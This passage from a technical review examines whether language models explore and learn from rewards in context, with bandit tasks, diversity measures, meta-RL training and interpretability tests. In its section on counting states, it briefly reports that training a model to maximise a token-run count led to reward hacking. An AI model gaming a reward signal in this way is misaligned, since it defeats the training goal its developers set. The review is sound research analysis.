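A and C look almost identical, but A is right and C is wrong. A and B have different steps but simplify to the same formula, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). A measure of textual similarity would therefore pair A with C, while a measure based on the formula would pair A with B.

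| Measure | Two attempts differ if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the text | Any character differs | Counts rewording as exploration |
| Exact match of the result | Their answers or test outputs differ | Merges different methods that give the same result |
| Program structure | Their syntax trees differ | Counts a useless extra line as a new program |
| Embedding distance | A neural network maps their texts to distant points | Can miss a one-character change that fixes a bug |
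| Distinct states visited | One reaches a situation that the other doesn't | Tends to rise with length |

Matching answers by their results reveals a lot of repetition. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* had Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct write independent answers to Python problems, and found that about 78% of the failed programs gave exactly the same failing test output as an earlier one. On a set of mathematics problems, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer. Different programs can fail with the same output, so comparing syntax trees would probably have shown less repetition.

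Counting states measures exploration only if the states are meaningful. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct short runs of tokens within a single answer. This count had a correlation above 0.96 with the answer's length, so it mostly measured length. They also report that training a model to directly maximise the count led to reward hacking.

In a text game, a state can be a room or an object, so a model can't increase the number of states by writing more. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in each of three text environments, with no task to complete, and measured how many of a set of checkpoints they covered. To test whether the exploration was useful, it compared how well a fixed agent, Qwen3-4B, did later tasks with and without that exploration. Open-source models explored little, and poor exploration could make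 Qwen3-4B's results worse.

### Variety and useful exploration

When readings are noisy, repeating a test can be more useful than trying something new, because a high value may be luck. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated laboratory tests with such readings and found that three of five models spent most of their budget on repeats. A list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and two of the models then made much better final choices on real protein data. These models apparently had trouble generating new candidates. A diversity score alone would not have distinguished this from a tendency to avoid exploring.

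Prior knowledge may explain when models run out of ideas. Karim and Keon scrambled the protein data so that no model could answer from memory. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models did help explore large sets of options when the options had meaningful descriptions, because the models could suggest suitable candidates.

A better measure of exploration is what the discoveries are worth. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) calculates the best return that an ideal player could get from what the agent has found. The missing reward then splits into two parts:

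best possible − actual = (best possible − best from discoveries) + (best from discoveries − actual).

Suppose the best possible score is 100, the agent could score 80 using what it discovered, and it actually scores 60. It lost 20 points through poor exploration and another 20 by not using what it had found. This calculation requires a task whose best solution is known, which rules out creative writing.

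*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such tasks with traps, which are decent solutions that are easy to find and distract from better ones. In one task, the model searches a tree with hidden rewards, where some branches start well but barely improve. GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward with 36 queries and 77% with 60. A program of a few lines, which favoured promising branches but chose among them at random, reached 94% and 97%. The size of this gap depends partly on how well the simple program suits the traps. On another task, finding the peak of a hidden curve, GPT-5's score fell from 85% to 72% when the budget rose from 36 queries to 48. Extra queries can't lower the best result of a given run, so either the drop was due to chance or the model searched differently with the larger budget.

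Splitting the budget into several independent runs improved the models' results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that it can't improve an ideal strategy on these tasks. The history therefore seems to make the models explore less. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* found a similar pattern when its program periodically cleared the model's last attempt and feedback from the prompt. The model solved the most problems at least once when the program cleared them every two steps. Its average accuracy was highest when the program never cleared them, but it solved fewer problems.

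### Who decides when to explore

In the preset variant of Song and colleagues' loop, the experimenter decides when the model should explore and when it should exploit by alternating the instructions, so the oscillating score is no evidence that the model weighs exploration against exploitation. If the prompt asked for exploration every third round instead of every second, the score of a model that followed the instructions should oscillate with a period of three rounds.

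In the autonomous variant, every prompt describes both options and tells the model to pick one. Song and colleagues don't report how often it picked each, or how much its attempts differed. An experimenter would have to ask the model to name its choice, then use a diversity measure to check that the attempt matches that choice, because a model can label an attempt as exploration and then rewrite its previous answer.

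The next step is to test what the choice depends on. Using the same past attempts in both conditions, the experimenter changes only their rewards:

reward response = P(explore | best reward is low) − P(explore | best reward is high).

A positive value means that the model explores less once it has something worth improving. The experimenter could test its response to uncertainty by keeping the rewards the same and comparing a history of five attempts with the same opening to a history of five attempts with different openings. The experimenter could also state how many rounds are left, as in the horizon task. Song and colleagues' instruction doesn't include this information. A model that explores to learn should explore less in the last round. The experimenter should also vary the order of the two options, since some models favour whichever comes first.

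Song and colleagues also ran three conditions that changed the instruction. They compared them by running maximum, using GPT-4.1 and, for ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Condition | Instruction in each round | Rewards shown | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | Alternates between differing and improving | True | Among the best |
| Autonomous | Pick one of the two | True | Among the best |
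| Exploitation only | Improve | True | Among the best |
| Exploration only | Differ | None | Much worse |
| No instruction | None | True | Plotted but not discussed |

The exploitation-only result suggests that the loop can work without an instruction to explore. The model may vary its answers because it is trying to improve them, or random sampling may add enough variety, as it did for Llama in the bandit task. In either case, the loop's success is not evidence that the model balances exploration and exploitation.

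### Sampling without replacement

Best-of-N wastes tries on answers it has already drawn. A model that follows an instruction never to repeat an answer is *sampling without replacement*, so it can beat best-of-N without using any rewards.

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one of which is right. In the even case, the model gives each answer a 10% chance. In the uneven case, it gives one wrong answer a 55% chance and each of the others, including the right one, a 5% chance. When the model can't repeat an answer, it chooses among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before. The table shows the chance that the model has found the right answer.

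| Tries | Even, repeats allowed | Even, no repeats | Uneven, repeats allowed | Uneven, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The advantage is larger in the uneven case because the favourite answer uses up only one try. The chance that the newest attempt is right also rises in this case, from 5% on the first try to 8% on the second and 11% on the fifth, even if the run continues after a success. A rising score for the newest attempt therefore rules out independent sampling but not sampling without replacement.

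The Game of 24 also has a finite answer space. Four different numbers allow at most 36 first steps, because each of the six pairs has a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. There are at most 18 second steps and six third steps, so there are at most 3,888 sequences. A model that chose evenly among them would rarely repeat itself in 50 tries. But language models produce some answers much more often than others, and *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) notes that ordinary sampling from such a concentrated distribution can produce many duplicates.

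A fairer baseline than best-of-N is therefore a program that prevents repeats without showing the model its earlier answers. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities of whole sequences and keeps the k sequences with the highest results. *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (2020) draws unique sequences one at a time, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose the number in advance. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the program can keep drawing until it has 50 different answers. With any of these methods, the experimenter still has to decide whether 6 × 4 and 4 × 6 count as different answers.

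### What the exploration-only condition rules out

The poor result in the exploration-only condition doesn't rule out sampling without replacement as an explanation, even though the condition seems to test it: the model has to avoid its past attempts and gets no rewards.

GPT-4.1 may not have followed the instruction to avoid repeating itself. Song and colleagues don't measure how often the model repeated itself, and in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, an instruction not to repeat failures barely reduced repetition. If GPT-4.1 kept repeating itself, the condition didn't test sampling without replacement.

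If the model did obey, the instruction may have been too strict. It requires a response that is "completely different for any steps" from every earlier attempt. Taken literally, this means the model can't start with 9 + 10 again after attempt C, so it can't make the small correction that leads to A. Sampling without replacement would exclude only C. A model that followed the instruction literally would run out of first steps after at most 36 attempts, but the run lasts 50 rounds. The exploration-only instruction also doesn't require a good answer, whereas the autonomous prompt requires the model to follow the task correctly even when it explores.

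This condition changes both the instruction and the rewards, but a two-by-two design can separate their effects. The experimenter runs the loop with and without an instruction not to repeat whole answers, each time with either true rewards or rewards drawn at random from the pool of real ones. The scores below are invented.

| Instruction, true rewards | Instruction, random rewards | No instruction, true rewards | No instruction, random rewards | Likely meaning |
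|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | Avoiding repeats helps, and the rewards don't matter |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | The model uses the rewards and doesn't need the instruction |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | The rewards help only when the instruction adds variety |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 40 | Both help, separately |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Neither helps |

A diversity measure should accompany every score. If the instruction doesn't reduce repetition, equal scores with and without it show only that the model did not follow it. Another condition with no history would show how much the past attempts alone contribute.

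Song and colleagues already have rough versions of three of the four cells: the full loop, the loop with zero rewards, and the loop with no instruction. A run with neither an instruction nor true rewards would fill the fourth.

### Training models to explore

Developers can also train a language model to explore across attempts, as RL² did with small networks. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task, with a written reflection after each failure. Their method, LaMer, credits each attempt with part of the reward from later ones:

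credit for attempt n = its own return + γ × (return of attempt n + 1) + γ² × (return of attempt n + 2) + …

With the paper's setting of γ = 0.6, a failed first attempt followed by a success with a reward of 1 receives a credit of 0.6. In ordinary RL, the first attempt would receive no credit, even if it revealed information needed to succeed on the second.

LaMer's success rate exceeded that of ordinary RL by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 points on Minesweeper and 19 points on a simulated shopping site. On Minesweeper, its attempts were also more varied. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the click sequences, −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of attempts that follow sequence i. The entropy of n attempts can't exceed log n, so it is only comparable between samples of the same size.

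Before this training, the history hardly helped. With up to three attempts, the original Qwen3-4B solved 8.6% of Minesweeper boards with a plain prompt and 9.8% with written reflections on its failures. On Sokoban, the figures were 12.9% and 12.1%. LaMer is therefore good evidence that training can produce exploration in context, but it doesn't show that ordinary models already explore this way.

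Wang and colleagues counted token runs, but the count mostly tracked length. They also trained models to reason for longer when their answers were wrong, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those used in training. The model explores within a single answer and sees no rewards while it writes, so the improvement isn't in-context reinforcement learning.

### Agents that keep their experience

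A drop in exploration can be a sign of learning. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments, 109 tasks in all. When the prompt retained past attempts and their outcomes, average success rose from 28.8% to as much as 49.4%, and the agent looked up much less information. In a suite of simulated apps, it almost stopped consulting the documentation. In one ScienceWorld task, it surveyed its surroundings about twice per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts. An agent whose weights had been updated through RL, but with no past attempts in its prompt, surveyed its surroundings about five times per attempt and succeeded in five of 16.

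But the agent with retained experience also skipped checks that depended on the current task. When repairing database queries, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any query first. Success on these tasks still rose slightly, but so did the number of wrong submissions. A single count of information-gathering actions would mix lookups the agent no longer needed with checks it still needed, so the experimenter should count lookups about the shared environment separately from checks on the current answer.

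Adding RL updates to the weights restored many of these checks without bringing back the repeated lookups. The best version reached an average success rate of 51.6%. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the checks caused the improvement, and one of their examples supports this caution. On a task to split an electricity bill, the agent with both retained experience and RL updates succeeded in all 16 attempts but inspected the final result in only seven.

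Changing the environment partway through would test whether an agent looks things up less often because it has less left to learn. The experimenter could rename some functions in the simulated apps and tell the agent that an update had changed some names. An agent that responds to uncertainty should start reading the documentation again, while one that just copies its recent, shorter attempts should keep calling the old names, at least until those calls fail.

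## Testing which learning procedure the behaviour matches

Reward ablations and replay rates test whether rewards affect a model's behaviour, but not whether it runs a particular RL algorithm. Each algorithm has its own *update rule*, which determines how much a new reward changes the player's estimate of an arm's value. To tell two rules apart, an experimenter needs histories for which the rules give different estimates.

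Two rewards are enough. Suppose a player has tried an arm twice and received one reward of 1 and one of 0. A common rule keeps a running estimate V and moves it part of the way towards each new reward r:

V ← V + α × (r − V).

Here α is the *learning rate* and r − V is the *prediction error*, the gap between the reward the player got and the one it expected. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.5, a reward of 1 followed by 0 moves V to 0.5 and then to 0.25, while 0 followed by 1 leaves V at 0 and then raises it to 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, ends with an average estimate of 0.5 in both cases, because only the numbers of successes and failures matter. If another arm has an estimate of 0.4, a greedy player using the running estimate leaves the first arm after 1 then 0 but stays with it after 0 then 1. A greedy player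 using the Bayesian estimate stays in both cases.

Order dependence is therefore evidence against simple Bayesian updating but not against reinforcement learning, which has used running estimates for decades. Giving recent rewards more weight is sensible if an arm's success rate drifts, because they are then more informative, and a Bayesian who expected drift would do the same. Order independence doesn't show that the learner is Bayesian, either. If the learning rate on the nth try is 1/n, V is the average reward, which doesn't depend on order. The greedy and UCB rules use this average.

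The position of a choice in the prompt also affects how often a model repeats it, so the experimenter should swap rewards only between rounds where the player chose the same arm. The sequence of choices then stays the same, and any change in the next choice must come from the order of the rewards.

### Networks trained to act like a Bayesian

The most thorough test of this kind is by Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They studied small transformers trained for bandit tasks, starting with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a design from 2023. Its training repeats three steps:

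1. A program creates a bandit with randomly drawn average rewards.
2. Some player, possibly a random one, produces a history of choices and rewards.
3. The network learns to predict the best arm from that history.

The program knows the best arm because it created the bandit. In a new bandit, the trained network has only the history.

In theory, this training produces Thompson sampling. The ideal prediction from a history is the probability that each arm is the best one, and Thompson sampling chooses each arm with that probability. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) shows how attention heads could count how many times each action occurred and add up its rewards. This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training on limited data may not find them.

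Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy and tested them on four-layer networks, which are far smaller than any current language model.

### Equal evidence should lead to equal choices

For a bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1, a Bayesian needs only the number of times the player chose each arm and the arm's total reward. Together these form a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that contains everything the history reveals about the arms' unknown average rewards. Two histories with the same sufficient statistic should lead a Bayesian to the same choice probabilities.

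Chen and colleagues changed histories in two ways that preserve these totals. *Sorting* puts the rounds in ascending order of reward. *Replacement* gives each arm new rewards with the same average, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 might become 0.45 and 0.55. For each of 5,000 new bandits, they calculated the difference between the network's choice probabilities before and after the change. They used Hotelling's test, a version of the paired t-test for several quantities at once, to check whether the average difference was zero for every arm. DPT failed all 56 tests, and the largest p-value was about 0.0002.

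These p-values are strong evidence of a violation, but they don't measure its size. With 5,000 histories, a change of 0.1 percentage points in one arm's average probability would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if the change had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across histories.

Averaging also hides most of the sensitivity to order that the test is meant to find. In two of the three types of bandit, all five arms draw their true averages from the same distribution. A network that treated the arms alike would choose each of them 20% of the time on average, with or without sorting, so it could pass even if its choices were extremely sensitive to order. DPT's failures on these bandits mean that the changed histories shifted its average preference towards particular arms. A posterior sampler would not do that, but the result doesn't show how much a typical choice depends on order. The experimenter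 could measure this by calculating the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in choice probability, for each history and then averaging it.

The changed histories are also unusual. In the bandits with continuous rewards, an arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3 during training, but the standard deviation of the replacement rewards was nearly 0.6. An exact Bayesian who knew the true noise level would ignore this difference, but it might affect a network that had learned a good approximation for ordinary histories.

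Chen and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to order caused the failures. They removed the network's information about position, so sorting could no longer affect its choices. The network still failed every replacement test, so sensitivity to order is at most part of the explanation.

### Forecasts should not drift predictably

The other condition is that the model must not expect its estimates to rise or fall on average. For example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior expects an untried arm to succeed with probability 0.5. A success would raise that estimate to 2/3 and a failure would lower it to 1/3. Since the Bayesian considers the two outcomes equally likely, the average of its possible future estimates is 0.5, the same as its current estimate. If it could predict that its estimate would rise, it should have raised it already. Mathematicians call a quantity with no predictable drift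 a *martingale*.

The experimenter gives the network a history, has it generate further choices and rewards, and records its choice probabilities at the end. Averaged over many simulated futures, these should equal the network's probabilities before the simulation. DPT predicts only the best arm, so it can't generate the rewards this test needs. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and that arm's reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next choice and reward.

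DPT′ failed every test, possibly because of its training target. Suppose arm A gives a reward half the time, and arm B either always gives one or never does, with equal probability. B is the best arm with probability 0.5. In a properly simulated round, the player chooses B half the time, and B then gives a reward half the time. The probability that B is best rises to 1 in a quarter of the simulations, falls to 0 in another quarter, and stays at 0.5 in the rest, so the average is still 0.5. But DPT′ has learned only the rewards of best arms, so whenever it chooses B, it also simulates a reward, and the average rises to 0.75. If the simulations use these predictions, as Chen and colleagues describe, even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail.

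GDPT doesn't have this problem, because it learns from whatever reward came next, so its results are more informative. It failed in all but two of the settings tested, and it failed every test with sorted or replaced rewards. But in bandits with normally distributed rewards, its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

A good score does not identify the algorithm, because regret depends only on how often a player chooses each arm, and many rules soon choose the best arm most of the time. A player can have the same total regret as Thompson sampling but choose differently after particular histories, so identifying its rule requires examining those choices.

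### The same test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had already applied the martingale test to ordinary language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave models 50 results of a simulated coin with a fixed bias and had them continue the sequence. If the share of heads in a model's continuations tends to rise as they get longer, the model's forecast is drifting.

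Across 25 further results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent across 100 results. When the data were normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition, even over a fairly short continuation. The other models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3, all now obsolete.

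Long continuations make the test harder to pass because occasional errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of losing the pattern at each step would lose it at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues mainly used short continuations for this reason. The models made no choices and received no rewards, so the results concern in-context prediction in general. To test ICRL, an experimenter would have to ask the model for its next choice and a forecast of the reward. A test that swaps rewards within an arm is easier to run because it needs only the model's choice probabilities, and it would work on any current model.

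### Fitting learning rates to choices

Another approach is to ask which update rule best predicts the choices a model actually made. Researchers usually combine the running estimate with a rule for choosing:

P(choose a) ∝ exp(β × V(a)).

A low β means noisier choices, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula. A program then searches for the values of α and β that make the observed choices most probable.

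Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues applied this method to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). In each of 50 runs, Claude made 96 visits to four imaginary casinos with two slot machines each. A learning rule with separate rates for good and bad surprises fit its choices better than a rule with a single rate. The average rates were 0.87 after a good surprise and 0.10 after a bad one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a player with these rates raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.935 after a win but lowers it only to 0.45 after a loss. Such a player would also fail the martingale test, because the two updated estimates average 0.69 rather than the original 0.5.

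The asymmetry depended on whether the model had chosen the machine. When the prompt also included what the unchosen machine would have paid, the fitted learning rate for that machine was higher for bad news than for good. When someone else chose the machine, the two rates were about equal. Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained for bandit tasks with meta-reinforcement learning, so unequal updating is not evidence against reinforcement learning.

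A habit of repeating choices could also produce the same fit. With the fitted rates, a greedy player that wins once on a new machine leaves it for an untried one only after six losses in a row. A player with equal learning rates and a strong habit would also stay after most losses. The reported comparison for the first experiment was between one learning rate and two, so it doesn't show whether a second rate or a habit is the better addition. The other experiments don't rule out a habit either. A player that stays with its own machine will seem to ignore good news about the other one, and a habit of repeating one's own choices needn't extend to someone else's. Fitting a formula with a repetition term, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for their bandits, would help to distinguish a habit from unequal learning rates.

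Even within one formula, different parameters can predict nearly the same behaviour. For example, a player with α = 0.10 and β = 10 behaves nearly the same as one with α = 0.05 and β = 20 when both start with estimates of 0 and win on their first tries of one arm.

| Wins so far | Chance of choosing that arm again, α = 0.10 and β = 10 | Chance of choosing that arm again, α = 0.05 and β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
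| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 94% | 95% |

One player learns twice as fast as the other, but their choices are almost identical because early in a run they depend mostly on the product of α and β. This makes the two parameters hard to estimate separately, which is a risk in the two-armed bandit study by Wang and colleagues. They interpret their average learning rates, 0.09 to 0.22 when the arms were equal and 0.17 to 0.33 when they were not, as slow learning. But their fit capped β (their τ) at 5, and a limit on one parameter can distort the other, so these learning rates can be trusted only if the cap was appropriate.

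### Trying every test on known players first

Before interpreting a result from a language model, an experimenter should run the same test on agents whose rules are known. The test should identify a known learner (the *positive control*) as a learner, but not a known imitator (the *negative control*).

*Model recovery* tests whether model fitting can tell the candidate rules apart. Researchers simulate players that follow each rule on the same task, fit all the rules to each simulated player, and count how often the rule that player followed fits best. If the procedure often misclassifies a simulated player with a strong habit as one that learns faster from wins, it can't support the conclusion that a language model learns faster from wins.

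The table shows the results some simple programs should produce on a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. "Forecast" means the player's estimate of an arm's average reward, tracked over rounds that the player simulates from its own estimates.

| Known player | All rewards swapped between two arms | Rewards exchanged within one arm | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior | Choices change | No change | Stays level |
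| Running estimate, one learning rate | Choices change | Choices can change | Stays level |
| Running estimate, faster learning from wins | Choices change | Choices can change | Rises |
| Chooses each arm as often as it appears in the history | No change | No change | None |

The imitator in the last row would satisfy both of Chen and colleagues' conditions. Its choices depend only on how often each arm appears, which sorting and replacement don't change. Its probability of choosing each arm also stays the same on average. If A accounts for six of ten past choices, the imitator chooses A with probability 0.6, and A's share becomes 7/11 if it does and 6/11 if it doesn't. The expected share, 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, is still 0.6. A player can therefore pass both tests while ignoring every reward, so the tests provide evidence about learning only when combined with one that changes the rewards.

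Networks trained for ICRL are useful positive controls because they are transformers, like language models, but their training is known. Laskin and colleagues trained one by algorithm distillation on the records of a UCB player in bandits with ten arms. The odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward in 95% of the training tasks, while the even-numbered arms were more likely to do so in 95% of the test tasks. The network still learned to find the good arms, and did so better than a network trained by the RL² method. A network trained only on expert play did poorly on both the familiar and the reversed tasks. A good test of ICRL should therefore clearly distinguish the network trained on learning histories from the one trained on expert play.

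Song and colleagues cite the reversed arms as evidence that such networks run some RL algorithm in their forward pass, which they call the only plausible explanation. The result rules out the possibility that the network simply memorised that odd arms are the rewarding ones, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. The reversal also wasn't entirely new to the network, since 5% of its training tasks favoured even arms. Comparing the network's choices with UCB's after identical histories would test more directly whether it had learned UCB.

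Bandit programs can't write code or stories, but an experimenter can build controls for open-ended tasks from a language model. To make a known imitator, a program shows the model its past attempts without rewards and adds the rewards to the records only after the model has answered. To make a known reward user, a program selects the highest-rewarded past attempt and asks the model to revise it. Randomising the rewards must leave the imitator's expected score unchanged and should lower the reward user's. If a test on 40 problems can't detect that drop, then finding no significant effect in an ordinary feedback loop is very weak evidence that the model ignores rewards.

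### Looking for the procedure inside the model

Different learning procedures can produce the same choices, so it would help to observe the computation itself. Song and colleagues made a start with an attention experiment on 32 layers of Qwen3-32B, in which 597 of 2,048 heads tracked the rewards. These heads were more common in the earlier layers, with about 30 per layer in the first six analysed and 12 per layer in the last six.

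The experiment shows that the model reads the rewards, but not that these heads drive any improvement, because Song and colleagues did not switch the heads off to see whether the model's answers changed. Attention patterns can also be a poor guide to what matters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* started from the hypothesis that certain early heads, which matter when a model handles rare labels, would attend to the labels in its examples. It dropped the hypothesis because the heads mostly attended to other parts of the prompt. To test whether the reward-tracking heads have a causal role, an experimenter could switch them off and repeat the reward ablation. If they carry the reward's influence, true rewards should lose their advantage over random ones, and switching off the same number of other heads should have less effect.

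Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did intervene. They looked for a specific quantity from RL, the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current value of the action taken).

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In *Q-learning*, a standard RL algorithm, the player adds a fraction α of the error δ to its estimate for the action. Suppose an action has a value of 0.2 and brings no reward, but leads to a place where the best action has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The error is large even though the reward is zero, which distinguishes it from a signal that only records rewards.

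In the main task, Llama 3 70B first chose left or right. This choice earned no reward but led to one of two places, where the model chose again for a reward. Each of the 100 runs had 30 attempts, and the choices in the first seven were random. The model did clearly better than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not.

Q-learning fitted the larger model's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards, with misfit scores of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively. The total difference is strong evidence for Q-learning over this alternative, but it comes from many small differences. Across the 4,600 choices the model made itself, Q-learning gave each choice a probability about 3% higher on average (for example, 0.515 instead of 0.50). A third rule, which repeated frequent past actions, scored 5,745, worse than chance. A repetition rule with an adjustable strength could always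 match chance by setting the strength to zero, so the version tested was a weak alternative. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning.

To find the error signal, they trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-matching feature, in block 34 of the model's 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, so the two shared about a third of their variance. Setting this feature to zero before each choice made the model perform significantly worse and act less like a Q-learner. Setting the block's least correlated feature to zero did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. Forcing the error feature to a strongly negative value also weakened later features that tracked the error and the values of actions.

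In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, even though the moves were the same. Switching off four features that closely tracked the error made the predictions worse, while switching off control features had little effect.

These interventions are much stronger evidence than correlations alone, but they don't establish that Llama runs Q-learning. A feature that tracks surprise would also correlate with the temporal-difference error, and removing it could impair many kinds of learner. The controls are also weak, because a feature chosen for its low correlation with the error may have little effect on the task anyway. A better control would be a feature that is as active and affects the model's output as much, but doesn't track the error.

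Demircan and colleagues found a similar signal in a task without rewards, where Llama predicted the next item in a random walk through a network of linked items. Switching off the feature that matched this signal lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The computation may therefore be a general method of prediction that Llama also applies to rewards, which would help to explain how training on text could produce it.

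A more specific intervention would test the direction of the update. Under Q-learning, raising the error signal after an action should make the model more likely to repeat that action in the same situation, and lowering it should make the model less likely to do so. A larger change to the signal should have a larger effect, and choices in unrelated situations should stay the same. The experiment would also have to cover more models, since Demircan and colleagues found these features in only one model, using autoencoders trained separately for each task.
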